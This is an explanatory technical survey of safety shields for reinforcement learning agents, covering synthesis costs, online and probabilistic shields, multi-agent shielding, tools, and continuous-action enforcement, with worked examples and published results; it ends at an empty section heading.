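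This problem arises because a circuit doesn't detect the correction. One test used a faulty bus arbiter, a circuit that decides when devices may use a shared connection. The arbiter started a data transfer one step too early. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter kept counting the steps of a transfer that wasn't happening. The shield and arbiter were in sync again only after the count finished. A learning agent normally observes the state that the corrected action produces and chooses its next action from there, so its shield generally doesn't need a recovery period.

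The time to synthesise a k-stabilizing shield can grow exponentially with the number of states in the specification's automaton, because the shield tracks several possible states. A shield for a learning agent avoids this growth because it tracks only one state of the game, which the observations and executed actions determine.

### What synthesis costs in practice

Solving a game takes time linear in its size, but the game can be very large. Each added feature of the environment multiplies the number of states, so ten yes-or-no features make the model up to 1,024 times as large. The published times below are only a rough guide because they come from different programs and computers.

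| System | Source | Time to synthesise the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Alshiekh and colleagues | 0.6 seconds |
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | Alshiekh and colleagues | 2 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Alshiekh and colleagues | 2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | Bloem and colleagues | less than 1 second |
| Bus arbiter, 18 automaton states, 4 outputs | Bloem and colleagues | 242 seconds |
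| Bus arbiter, 12 automaton states, 7 outputs | Bloem and colleagues | unfinished after an hour |

The car moves through an area of 480 × 480 pixels, but its shield receives only the sides on which a wall is less than 60 pixels away, which keeps the game small. The number of signals matters as well as the number of states. For the bus arbiter, synthesis timed out on the smaller automaton. The finished shields can be compact. The one for the traffic lights needs 41 logic gates and 5 memory cells.

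*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the most advanced approaches can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

### Computing the shield while the agent runs

An offline shield covers every state, including many the agent never visits. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the analysis to states the agent could reach soon. The method suits agents that don't have to make a decision at every step. A robot driving down a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the shield can use that time to analyse the next decision.

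This method was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake collects apples and tries not to hit the other one or itself. A snake can turn only at crossings. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield builds a small model of what could happen until the next crossing and for a fixed number of steps after it, called the horizon. The model includes every route the other snake might take. For each corridor leading away from the crossing, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon, and it blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one. If the other snake makes a decision before the agent's snake reaches the crossing, the shield can update its results.

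With a horizon of up to 17 steps, all of these computations took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, because a longer horizon contains more crossings at which either snake could turn. The snakes' length had little effect on computation time.

For comparison, the paper cites an offline shield for a similar game with a horizon of 10 steps, which took about six hours to compute. The games and computers differ, so the exact ratio of computation times means little, but the offline computation has to cover thousands of decisions that may never come up.

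In 100 test games with a horizon of 15, an agent that trained and played with the shield won 96, while an agent without a shield won 54. The shielded agent lost no training games to collisions.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues give no upper limit on the computation time, so the agent may reach a decision before the shield has finished and must be able to wait. This rules out systems like the car approaching the wall, which keeps moving and has to choose a speed at every step.

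A shield with a limited horizon can also miss a danger until it is too late to avoid it. Suppose the car is at (6, 2) on the dry road and the shield looks two steps ahead. Accelerating leads to (3, 3), and braking from there leads to (1, 2). The car hasn't crashed after two steps, so the shield allows the acceleration. But (3, 3) is losing, and the car hits the wall at the third step. Looking three steps ahead is enough for every state in this example, because the backward computation needed two rounds to find all the losing states and the agent's own action adds one more step. In general, the number of rounds determines how far ahead a shield has to look, but a designer who can run the full backward computation doesn't need a limited lookahead.

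### Looking ahead in a simulator

Some systems have a simulator but no model that a program can analyse. Atari 2600 games, which researchers often use to test learning agents, are one example. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) build a shield that uses the emulator, the program that imitates the console, as its model.

They first wrote 43 safety properties for 31 games. Some apply to many games, such as not losing a life, while others are specific to one, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. They then tested agents trained with several leading methods of the time, playing each game from 30 slightly different starting points. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Agents that scored well also tended to be safer, but high scores didn't ensure that they avoided even simple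 violations.

Before each action, the shield saves the state of the game, plays H steps ahead in the emulator, and then returns to the saved state. It forbids an action if no sequence of later actions keeps the game safe for those H steps. One safe sequence is enough to allow an action because the emulator is deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same result. If the environment could respond in several ways, the shield would have to check every possible response.

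An Atari game has up to 18 actions per step, so looking five steps ahead can mean checking 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences. The shield usually checks far fewer because it first tries the actions that the agent would choose, and explores alternatives only if those lead to a violation.

With H = 5, both agents that Giacobbe and colleagues shielded satisfied every property classed as shallow, meaning that a violation always results from actions in the last 10 frames. For example, an agent can avoid overheating its gun by not firing. But 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run of one agent, and 21 in every run of the other, with or without the shield. In the game Bowling, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, which is much further ahead than the shield can search.

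When the shield finds no safe sequence, it lets the agent's action through. It therefore guarantees only that the agent won't take an action that makes a violation within H steps unavoidable if another action would leave it avoidable.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a model that the agent learns from experience. The method also trains a neural network to estimate violations beyond the steps the model simulates. These predictions can be wrong, and the paper's guarantees are bounds on the probability of predicting a violation correctly.

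### Several agents

Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell. Each can safely move into it if the other stays put, but they collide if both move. A shield that checked each robot separately, assuming the other stood still, would allow both moves. The shield has to check the robots' actions together or follow a priority order set in advance.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) studies both a joint shield and several smaller ones that divide the work. The joint, or centralized, shield observes all the agents and corrects their combined action. When it intervenes, it changes the actions of as few agents as possible, so in this example it would stop only one robot.

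The joint game grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four robots in a 9 × 9 grid have 81⁴, or about 43 million, combinations of positions. If each robot has five actions, every state has 625 combined actions.

Factored shields avoid this by dividing the state space instead of the agents. Each shield covers whichever agents are currently in one part of the space, such as a section of the grid. When an agent crosses into another part, that part's shield takes over. The number of shields doesn't depend on the number of agents.

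In four grid worlds, factored shields prevented every collision, and the agents learned policies about as good as with a centralized shield. In further tests with four agents, a centralized shield was infeasible, but factored shields still worked. In one of these tests, the agents earned less reward with factored shields than without shields, although the unshielded agents collided more often.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives each agent its own shield and combines the shields using assume-guarantee reasoning. One agent's shield is built on an assumption about another agent's behaviour, and the other agent's shield enforces that assumption. For example, the shield of a car in a queue could be built on the assumption that the car ahead never reverses, if that car's shield prevents reversing. Each shield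 then needs to account for only a small part of the system.

### Tools

*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that synthesises pre-shields and post-shields from a model and a specification. The program builds on Storm, a widely used model checker for systems with random behaviour. It can also produce "optimal" shields, which enforce a numerical objective, such as a low average cost, instead of a strict rule.

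In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer added a Python library that connects Tempest to the standard software for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk limit. Before training, the program computes the risk of every action in every state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It then allows the actions whose risk is within the limit. If the risk limit is zero and the property has no time limit, the result depends on which responses of the environment are possible, not on how likely they are, so it is the worst-case shield described above.

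They demonstrated a zero-risk shield in a grid where an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal without being caught, but the opponent kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training. The paper doesn't report how long synthesis took. The program stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to replace this with a symbolic method that handles sets of states at once. Bloem and colleagues' program already used such a method for part of its computation.

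Tempest synthesises shields for probabilistic environments. Pranger and Könighofer describe it as the only available tool that does so, but *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents another, for systems that behave randomly and combine continuous change with discrete events. This tool stores its shields as decision trees, which can take up much less space than a table with an entry for every state. A related tool, Uppaal Tiga, synthesises shields for games in which the timing of actions matters.

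All of these tools still require someone to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer automate this step for a collection of grid worlds by generating the model and the environment from the same description, so the two always match. For other environments, the user has to write the model and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states.

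## What can an enforcer guarantee when outcomes are random?

If an accident is always possible, an enforcer that rules out accidents has to forbid almost everything. A less restrictive enforcer keeps the probability of a violation below a limit. But strictly enforcing such a limit means interfering with some agents that would have respected it anyway.

### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the car's brakes fail once in every thousand uses, and the speed stays the same when they do. In a worst-case model, the brakes can fail every time, so a moving car might never stop. The winning region therefore contains only states with v = 0, so the shield never lets the car start moving.

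The guarantee would not hold if the model left out brake failures. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends including such failures in the model with their probabilities and keeping the probability of reaching a bad state low.

Even a probability limit can forbid too much if it covers unlimited time. Suppose a drone has a 0.1% chance of colliding in each minute of flight, whatever it does. The chance of a collision within 1,000 minutes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the flight goes on. Probabilistic shields therefore usually look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which might cover the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives a second reason, which is that its model is learned from observations and the model's errors add up as the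 shield looks further ahead.

### Computing the risk of an action

Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s. A program can compute it from the values for one step fewer:

- xₕ(s) = 1 if s is bad, for every h
- x₀(s) = 0 if s is not bad
- otherwise, xₕ(s) = the minimum of qₕ(s, a) over all actions a, where qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′

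The risk of action a in state s, written qₕ(s, a), is the probability of a violation within h steps if the agent takes a now and then acts as safely as possible. The computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

On the slippery road, suppose the car slips one cell further with probability 0.1 whenever it moves. At (5, 2), with a horizon of two steps or more, the risks are:

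| Action | Next state without a slip | Next state with a slip | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| Hold | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Accelerate | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | 1 |

The worst-case shield forbids holding because the car could slip twice in a row, while a shield that accepts risks up to 0.05 allows holding. A limit of 0.1 would also let the car park directly in front of the wall, which the worst-case shield prevents. Moving forward one cell from rest at d = 2 causes a crash only if the car slips.

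### Absolute and relative thresholds

With an absolute threshold, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed number ε. A lower ε favors safety but restricts the agent more. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports fewer collisions at lower values of ε in training runs with a simulated delivery drone.

An absolute threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action. With ε = 0.05, the shield lets the car hold its speed at (5, 2). If the car then slips to (2, 2), even braking has a risk of 0.1, so every action is over the threshold. The shield then needs a fallback, as it does outside the winning region.

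Jansen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield allows action a in state s if

δ · (risk of a) ≤ (lowest risk of any action in s).

The safest action always passes this test. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The designer can change δ while the agent runs, because the shield stores each action's risk. Jansen and colleagues lower δ to loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress on its task.

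But the relative rule has no fixed upper limit on the risk it allows. With δ = 0.5, it allows a risk of 0.04 where the safest action has a risk of 0.02, and a risk of 0.8 where the safest has 0.4. And if some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, unless δ is 0. At (5, 2) it would forbid holding the speed, as the worst-case shield does. An additive version, which uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, doesn't have this second problem.

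### A test on Pac-Man

Jansen and colleagues tested their relative shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They estimated the probabilities of the ghosts' moves by counting the moves ghosts made in small mazes. For one maze, the model had about 10¹² states. It left out the dots, which don't affect safety and would have raised the number of states to about 10⁵⁰.

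Even 10¹² states were too many to analyse at once, so the shield was computed separately for each decision, with a horizon of 10 steps. Ghosts too far away to reach the player in that time were left out. The risk from each remaining ghost was also computed separately, and the results were combined. This can underestimate the danger, since the best escape from one ghost may lead towards another.

The agent then learned for 300 games, each of which ended when it had collected all the dots or a ghost caught it.

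| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without the shield | Games won with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a lot against one ghost, but with three ghosts the shielded agent still lost 93% of its games. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

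In a second test, a forklift truck collected packages in a warehouse shared with other trucks, and the shield acted only at the crossings nearest the exit. Without a shield, the truck completed 16% of its runs. Shielding two, four and eight crossings raised the completion rate to 31%, 59% and 71%, respectively, and shielding more than eight made little difference. A shield that covers only the critical decisions can therefore provide most of the benefit, at least where designers know which decisions those are.

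### How acceptable risks add up

A threshold shield can exceed the limit on total risk even when its probabilities are exact and its horizon covers the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a four-step example. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the probability of a bad state over the whole run to 0.1, so the agent may take B once.

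A shield with ε = 0.1 allows B at the first step, because the agent could choose A from then on. If nothing bad happens, the shield allows B again at the second step for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, more than three times the limit.

The shield could instead record that the agent has taken B and block it the second time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* rejects this approach because such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict the agent for risks it has already survived. Past dangers are irrelevant to the agent's next decision, but someone who sends out a thousand robots and can accept a hundred accidents would have about 344 accidents with the threshold shield.

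Jansen and colleagues consider a stricter rule, which measures an action's risk as if the agent made the worst possible choices afterwards. This rule guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the four-step example it allows no action at the start. Even if the agent chooses A first, taking B three times afterwards would bring the risk to 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

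The worst-case shield is both sound and maximally permissive. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask whether a shield can be both for a probability limit ν. They measure the probability of ever reaching a bad state, counted from the start of the run, and call a policy safe if this probability is at most ν. The two requirements are then:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the policy that results from the shield's corrections is safe.
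- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes it.

When the limit ν is 0, the worst-case shield meets both requirements. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield meets both.

One example has five states. From the start, the run enters a left state or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In both, the agent can choose a cautious action, which is safe, or a risky one, which always leads to the bad state. The probability of reaching the bad state is limited to 0.5.

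| Choice in the left state | Choice in the right state | Probability of the bad state | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | 0 | yes |
| risky | cautious | 0.5 | yes |
| cautious | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

A safe shield has to correct the last policy in at least one of the two states. Suppose it blocks the risky action in the left state. In a run that goes left, the policy that is risky only on the left looks the same as the last policy, so the shield blocks it too, although it is safe. If the shield blocks the risky action in the right state instead, it interferes with the policy that is risky only on the right.

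More memory or computing power wouldn't help. The proof covers shields that have access to the whole history of the run and the probabilities with which the agent chose each action so far. But they lack the choice the agent would have made in the branch that the run didn't enter. An enforcer that could inspect the whole policy would have this information, but shields treat the agent as a black box.

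The conflict doesn't arise in worst-case enforcement because any run that reaches a bad state violates the specification, whatever happens in other runs. A probability limit applies to all possible runs together, so whether a risk is acceptable in one branch depends on what the agent would do in the others.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that can't observe the other branches needs an assumption about how the agent would act on them. Heck and colleagues assume for their optimistic shield that the agent would act as safely as possible there, and for their pessimistic shield that it would act as dangerously as possible.

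Both keep a running total. Let V⁻(s) and V⁺(s) be the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a bad state from s, over all policies. Let Q⁻(s, d) and Q⁺(s, d) be the same probabilities once the agent has made choice d in s. The choice d can be a single action or a random choice among several. Finally, let Prₖ be the probability, before the run begins, that it follows its actual course up to step k. The two totals are

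- incurred risk = Σₖ Prₖ · (Q⁻(sₖ, dₖ) − V⁻(sₖ))
- incurred safety = Σₖ Prₖ · (V⁺(sₖ) − Q⁺(sₖ, dₖ))

Incurred risk measures how much risk the agent has added compared with the safest policy, and incurred safety measures how much risk it has avoided compared with the most dangerous one. The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk, including that choice, is at most ν − V⁻(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The pessimistic shield allows a choice once the incurred safety is at least V⁺(s₀) − ν. Otherwise, each shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

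In the four-step example, taking B at the first step brings the incurred risk to 0.1, which is exactly the budget. Taking it again would add 0.9 × 0.1, so the optimistic shield refuses. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case, a total risk of 0.344, and has to see this fall to 0.1. That happens only after the agent has chosen A three times. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the results are:

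| Shield | When it allows B | Highest possible total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | never | 0 |
| Threshold, ε = 0.1 | at every step | 0.344 |
| Optimistic | once, at any step | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic | only at the last step | 0.1 |

The optimistic shield keeps the risk within the limit here because the run can avoid the bad state in only one way. Random choices create more branches. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between A and B at the first step and always takes B at the second, the optimistic shield allows both choices, and the total risk is 0.145. In the example with the left and right states, it allows the risky action in both, and the run is certain to reach the bad state. The pessimistic shield blocks that action in both states.

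Heck and colleagues proved that each shield meets one of the strong requirements and a weaker form of the other. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it ensures only that the choices so far could belong to a safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, and it interferes only if the choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy. Relative thresholds can fail even these weaker requirements. For example, if the limit and the risk of the safest action are both 0.1, a relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 0.2.

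### Saturated shields

In the left-right example, the pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. A shield could allow the risky action on the left, block it on the right, and still keep every agent within the limit of 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield **saturated** if it can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe.

The example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any p between 0 and 1, one of them lets the agent take the risky action with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. The worst-case total is 0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than the others overall, so someone has to decide where the agent may take risks. If the agent's task requires the risky action on the right, a shield that allows it only on the left prevents the agent from completing the task.

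Every MDP has a saturated shield, but the proof doesn't provide a general way to compute one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that become more permissive as they process more data. The first version allows only the safest actions. The program then goes through a log of the agent's behaviour, in which each entry pairs a history with the choice the agent made after it. It adds an entry to the list of allowed choices if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged list permits would stay within the limit. Every version is safe, and the sequence approaches a saturated shield but may never reach it.

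The order of the log matters because choices the program adds early use up the risk available for later ones. In the left-right example, the first risky action in the log uses the whole risk budget.

An **offline** shield uses a log recorded in advance. An **online** shield starts without data and updates after each episode, so it blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it in later episodes. Updating in the middle of an episode would be unsafe. Suppose a run can go left or right, and each side has a risky action. The shield would allow the risky action on whichever side the run went. Each update would be safe by itself, but an agent that always took the risky action would reach the bad state every time.

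### How the shields perform

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power manager for a battery-driven device, and two grids in which a drone makes deliveries. They used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that picks actions at random. The table shows the greedy agent's probability of reaching a bad state and the share of its choices that the shield allowed in the two drone grids, with a limit of 0.2.

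| Shield | Guarantees the limit? | Small grid: risk | Small grid: allowed | Large grid: risk | Large grid: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Additive threshold | no | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 92% |
| Optimistic | no | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 97% |
| Worst-case | yes | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Offline | yes | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |
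| Online | yes | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |

The figures for the optimistic and online shields are estimates from simulated 50-step episodes, which explains why the optimistic shield's risk in the small grid is slightly higher than the risk without a shield.

The pessimistic shield's guarantee is of little use here because the shield allowed practically the same choices as the worst-case shield in all four models. The optimistic shield blocked very few choices. The offline and online shields used most or all of the permitted risk and left the agent far more freedom than the worst-case shield did.

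In the large grid, the additive threshold was more permissive than any of the safe shields and still stayed within the limit. In the small grid, it blocked nothing, and the agent exceeded the limit. A designer would have to tune the threshold for each system and check the result. The original relative shield behaved exactly like the worst-case shield in every test, because all four models have a policy with no risk.

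The permissiveness of the offline and online shields requires extra storage. They base each decision on the whole history, so they have to store the histories after which each risky choice is allowed. The optimistic and pessimistic shields need only their running totals. The next table shows how many megabytes of memory each shield added for the greedy agent after construction from about a million steps. It includes a **memoryless** version of the offline shield, which bases its decisions only on the current state.

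| Model | States | Worst-case | Offline | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 4.5 | 40 | 72 | 42 |
| Power manager | 797 | 1.2 | 391 | 362 | 27 |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 1.7 | 229 | 432 | 194 |
| Large drone grid | about 87,000 | 10.5 | 126 | 99 | 117 |

Memory use depends more on how varied the agent's histories are than on the size of the model. The largest model needed less memory than the power manager, which has about a hundredth as many states. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps, so a million steps are often unnecessary.

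A shield that stores whole histories also generalises poorly. If the agent reaches a familiar state by a new route, the shield has no entry for that history and allows only the safest actions. This probably explains the results for the random agent, whose histories rarely repeat. In the small drone grid with a limit of 0.2, the offline shield allowed 72% of the agent's choices, no more than the worst-case shield, while the memoryless shield allowed 81%. But for the greedy agent in the large grid, the memoryless shield was as strict as the worst-case shield, because no risk could be allowed safely there without a record of the agent's earlier actions.

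Speed was less of a problem. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the worst-case shield. With 200-step episodes, it still took less than 4 milliseconds per decision.

These models are small, and every shield tested used their exact transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns transition probabilities instead.

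### Letting the agent divide the risk

Another approach, *ProSh* (2025), adds the remaining risk budget to the state. The agent chooses how to divide this budget among the possible next states. The average of the new budgets over those states must approximately equal the current budget, and each new budget must be large enough that some policy can stay approximately within it.

In the left-right example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, or the reverse. The shield then only has to check that the agent stays within the budget of the state it has reached. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent now provides information that an ordinary shield lacks, namely how much risk the agent would take in the other branch. However, the shield now works only with agents that choose budgets as well as actions.

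*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also extends the state, for finite MDPs where the safety-relevant part of the model is known. Its guarantee holds throughout learning, and the best policy in the extended MDP is also the best safe policy in the original. With a suitable learning algorithm, the agent therefore gets as much reward as the safety limit allows. *ProSh* doesn't need a known model, but its budget is an expected discounted cost, so later violations count for less than earlier ones.

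## What changes when actions are continuous?

An enforcer can test a finite list of actions one by one, but it has to describe the safe part of a continuous range as a set. To replace an unsafe action, it then has to search this set. If it can't describe the set exactly, it needs an approximation that may leave out some safe actions but contains no unsafe ones.

### Continuous states and continuous actions

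Continuous states make the winning region hard to compute, because the backward computation for finite games examines states one by one, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. Continuous actions cause a different problem: even when the winning region is known, the enforcer has to work out which actions keep the system inside it.

In the car example, let distance and speed be real numbers, with v still between 0 and 3 and the car still moving in steps. At each step the agent changes the speed by a, and the car then covers a distance equal to its new speed. A car that brakes fully from speed v covers

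S(v) = max(0, v − 1) + max(0, v − 2)

before it stops, so the winning region consists of the states with d > S(v). This formula replaces the table of winning states. Most systems have no such convenient formula.

If the agent can only choose a = −1, 0 or +1, the enforcer tests three actions, as before. If a can be any number from −1 to 1, the enforcer solves an inequality instead. A new speed w is safe if d − w > S(w). At d = 5 and v = 2, this means w < 8/3, so the safe actions are −1 ≤ a < 2/3. The car may therefore accelerate at any rate below two thirds of its maximum, while the discrete shield had to forbid all acceleration in this state.

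### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines continuous change, usually described by differential equations, with sudden jumps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a bouncing ball as its main example. In the air, gravity changes the ball's height and velocity smoothly. When the ball reaches the ground, its velocity reverses instantly and it loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if the ball is at least four metres up. The specification is that the ball never comes to rest.

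Maximally permissive enforcement is undecidable for hybrid systems in general because, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, many verification problems for these systems are undecidable. Continuous actions are not the cause, since the same difficulty can arise with only two actions, the number the player has in the ball example, if the dynamics are complicated enough.

One way around this is to keep the dynamics simple. Könighofer and colleagues cite work on storm-water ponds whose discrete behaviour depends only on clocks, a case that exact algorithms can solve. The other is to accept an enforcer that sometimes blocks safe actions, as most practical methods do.

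### Masking, replacement and projection

An enforcer can correct an agent in three ways, and each has a discrete and a continuous form. The table shows them for the car at d = 5 and v = 2, where the agent tries to accelerate fully.

| Correction | Three actions | Any a from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Masking:** remove unsafe choices beforehand | The agent chooses between "brake" and "hold". | The agent chooses a number in the safe interval. |
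| **Replacement:** substitute some safe action | The car brakes. | The car brakes fully, a = −1. |
| **Projection:** move to the nearest safe action | The car holds its speed. | The car accelerates at just under 2/3. |

Masking a list only requires crossing out entries, but masking a continuous range requires an agent whose outputs always land in the safe set, whatever its shape. For an interval, the enforcer can rescale the output so that −1 stands for the lower end and +1 for the upper end. Rescaling also changes actions that were already safe. At d = 5 and v = 2, an output of 0 becomes a = −1/6, so the car slows down slightly even though holding its speed would have been safe. An agent can adapt to this if it trains with the mask, but not if it has already finished learning.

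Replacement needs the least information about the safe set. The enforcer only has to check whether the agent's action is safe and have one safe alternative, such as full braking. However, the alternative may be far from the action the agent chose.

Projection stays as close to the agent's choice as possible, so it needs a measure of distance between actions. For the car, "hold" is closer to "accelerate" than "brake" is. For a robot that can go left, go right or wait, no such order exists. Even when actions are numeric, the result depends on the units. If an action consists of a steering angle and an acceleration, the designer has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as one metre per second squared.

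### When projection is easy

Let â be the agent's action and A(s) the set of safe actions in state s. Projection solves

minimise ‖a − â‖² over all a in A(s).

If â is already safe, the minimum is â itself, so the enforcer leaves it unchanged.

The problem is convex if A(s) is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. Any local minimum is then also the global one. If a few linear inequalities define A(s), projection is a small quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Control barrier functions, for example, provide such inequalities for many vehicles and robots. With a single inequality g·a ≤ b, no solver is necessary:

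a = â − max(0, g·â − b) · g / ‖g‖²

Suppose a robot's action is its velocity in two directions, and a nearby wall limits the first component to 0.5. The formula changes the action (1, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4), so the robot approaches the wall more slowly but moves along it at the same speed.

An obstacle straight ahead makes the problem non-convex. A car might have to steer at least 10 degrees left or right to avoid a crash. Projection then changes 1 degree left to 10 degrees left, and 1 degree right to 10 degrees right, so a small change in the agent's output makes a large difference to the car's path. With several action variables, a solver may also return a safe action that isn't the nearest, or fail to find any safe action in time even though one exists.

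A nearest safe action may not exist. In the car example, a must be less than 2/3, so 0.66 is closer to the agent's choice than 0.6, 0.666 is closer still, and so on. A small safety margin avoids this. If the car must stay at least 0.1 from the wall, the safe interval includes its upper end, and projection returns that value.

### Dividing the state space into cells

A common way to handle continuous states is to divide them into finitely many cells, usually boxes of equal size, and solve a safety game on the cells. The shield then allows the same actions everywhere in a cell. This finite abstraction is sound if it meets two conditions:

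- A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe.
- The game includes a transition from cell C to cell C′ under action a if any state in C can reach any state in C′ under a.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the cells is then also a shield for the original system. Extra transitions make the shield stricter than necessary, but a missing transition can invalidate the guarantee.

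The abstraction is conservative because the shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state in the cell. For example, suppose the cells have width 1 and a car can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The state (5, 2) shares its cell with (5, 2.9). Holding the speed is safe at (5, 2), but at (5, 2.9) it leads to (2.1, 2.9), from which the car can't stop in time. The shield therefore allows only braking in both states. Halving the cell width puts the two states in different cells, so the shield allows holding at (5, 2), but it also quadruples the number of cells.

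Fine grids become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. At 100 cells per dimension, a grid over the car's distance and speed has 10⁴ cells. A grid over a drone's three position and three velocity coordinates has 10¹² cells, and storing one byte for each would take a terabyte.

Continuous actions add to the checking a shield must do. A designer can restrict the agent to a finite set of values for each action variable, but with two variables and 100 values each, the shield has to check 10⁴ combinations in every cell. The shield can instead approve whole ranges of actions, but it then has to confirm that every action in a range is safe from every state in the cell.

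### Finding the transitions

Building the game requires finding which cells each cell can lead to. Reachability tools can compute a set guaranteed to include all of them, which keeps the shield sound but takes a long time. Brorholt and colleagues instead place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate every action from each point, and record the cells where the simulations end.

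They compared this method with the reachability tool JuliaReach on the bouncing ball. They tested the simulated shields with an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent might rarely attempt anything unsafe.

| Method | Cell width | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, n = 2 | 0.02 | 1 min 50 s | The test found a violation. |
| Simulation, n = 4 | 0.02 | 2 min 14 s | No violations in a million episodes |
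| Simulation, n = 4 | 0.01 | 19 min | No violations in a million episodes |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 0.01 | 24 h 30 min | The starting state counts as unsafe. |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 0.01 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

Simulation was about 130 times as fast on the finer grid, but it can miss a transition that starts between two sample points, while JuliaReach's shield comes with a proof. The ball's motion is linear between bounces, which favoured JuliaReach in this comparison because nonlinear systems are harder for reachability tools.

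Brorholt and colleagues explain that the abstraction often compensates for small sampling errors, because each cell's transitions include more behavior than any single state in it can produce. They found no violations in tests on three other systems either. The slowest shield, for an industrial oil pump with 1.1 million cells, took over five hours to compute.

In one of their results, a shield passed every such test even though the game used to compute it was missing transitions. The shield was for a circuit that raises the voltage of a direct current, and it was computed on a coarse grid with n = 2. With n = 3 and n = 4, the program found more transitions on the same grid and classified the starting state as unsafe. On finer grids, it found a shield for all three values of n.

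### Choosing better coordinates

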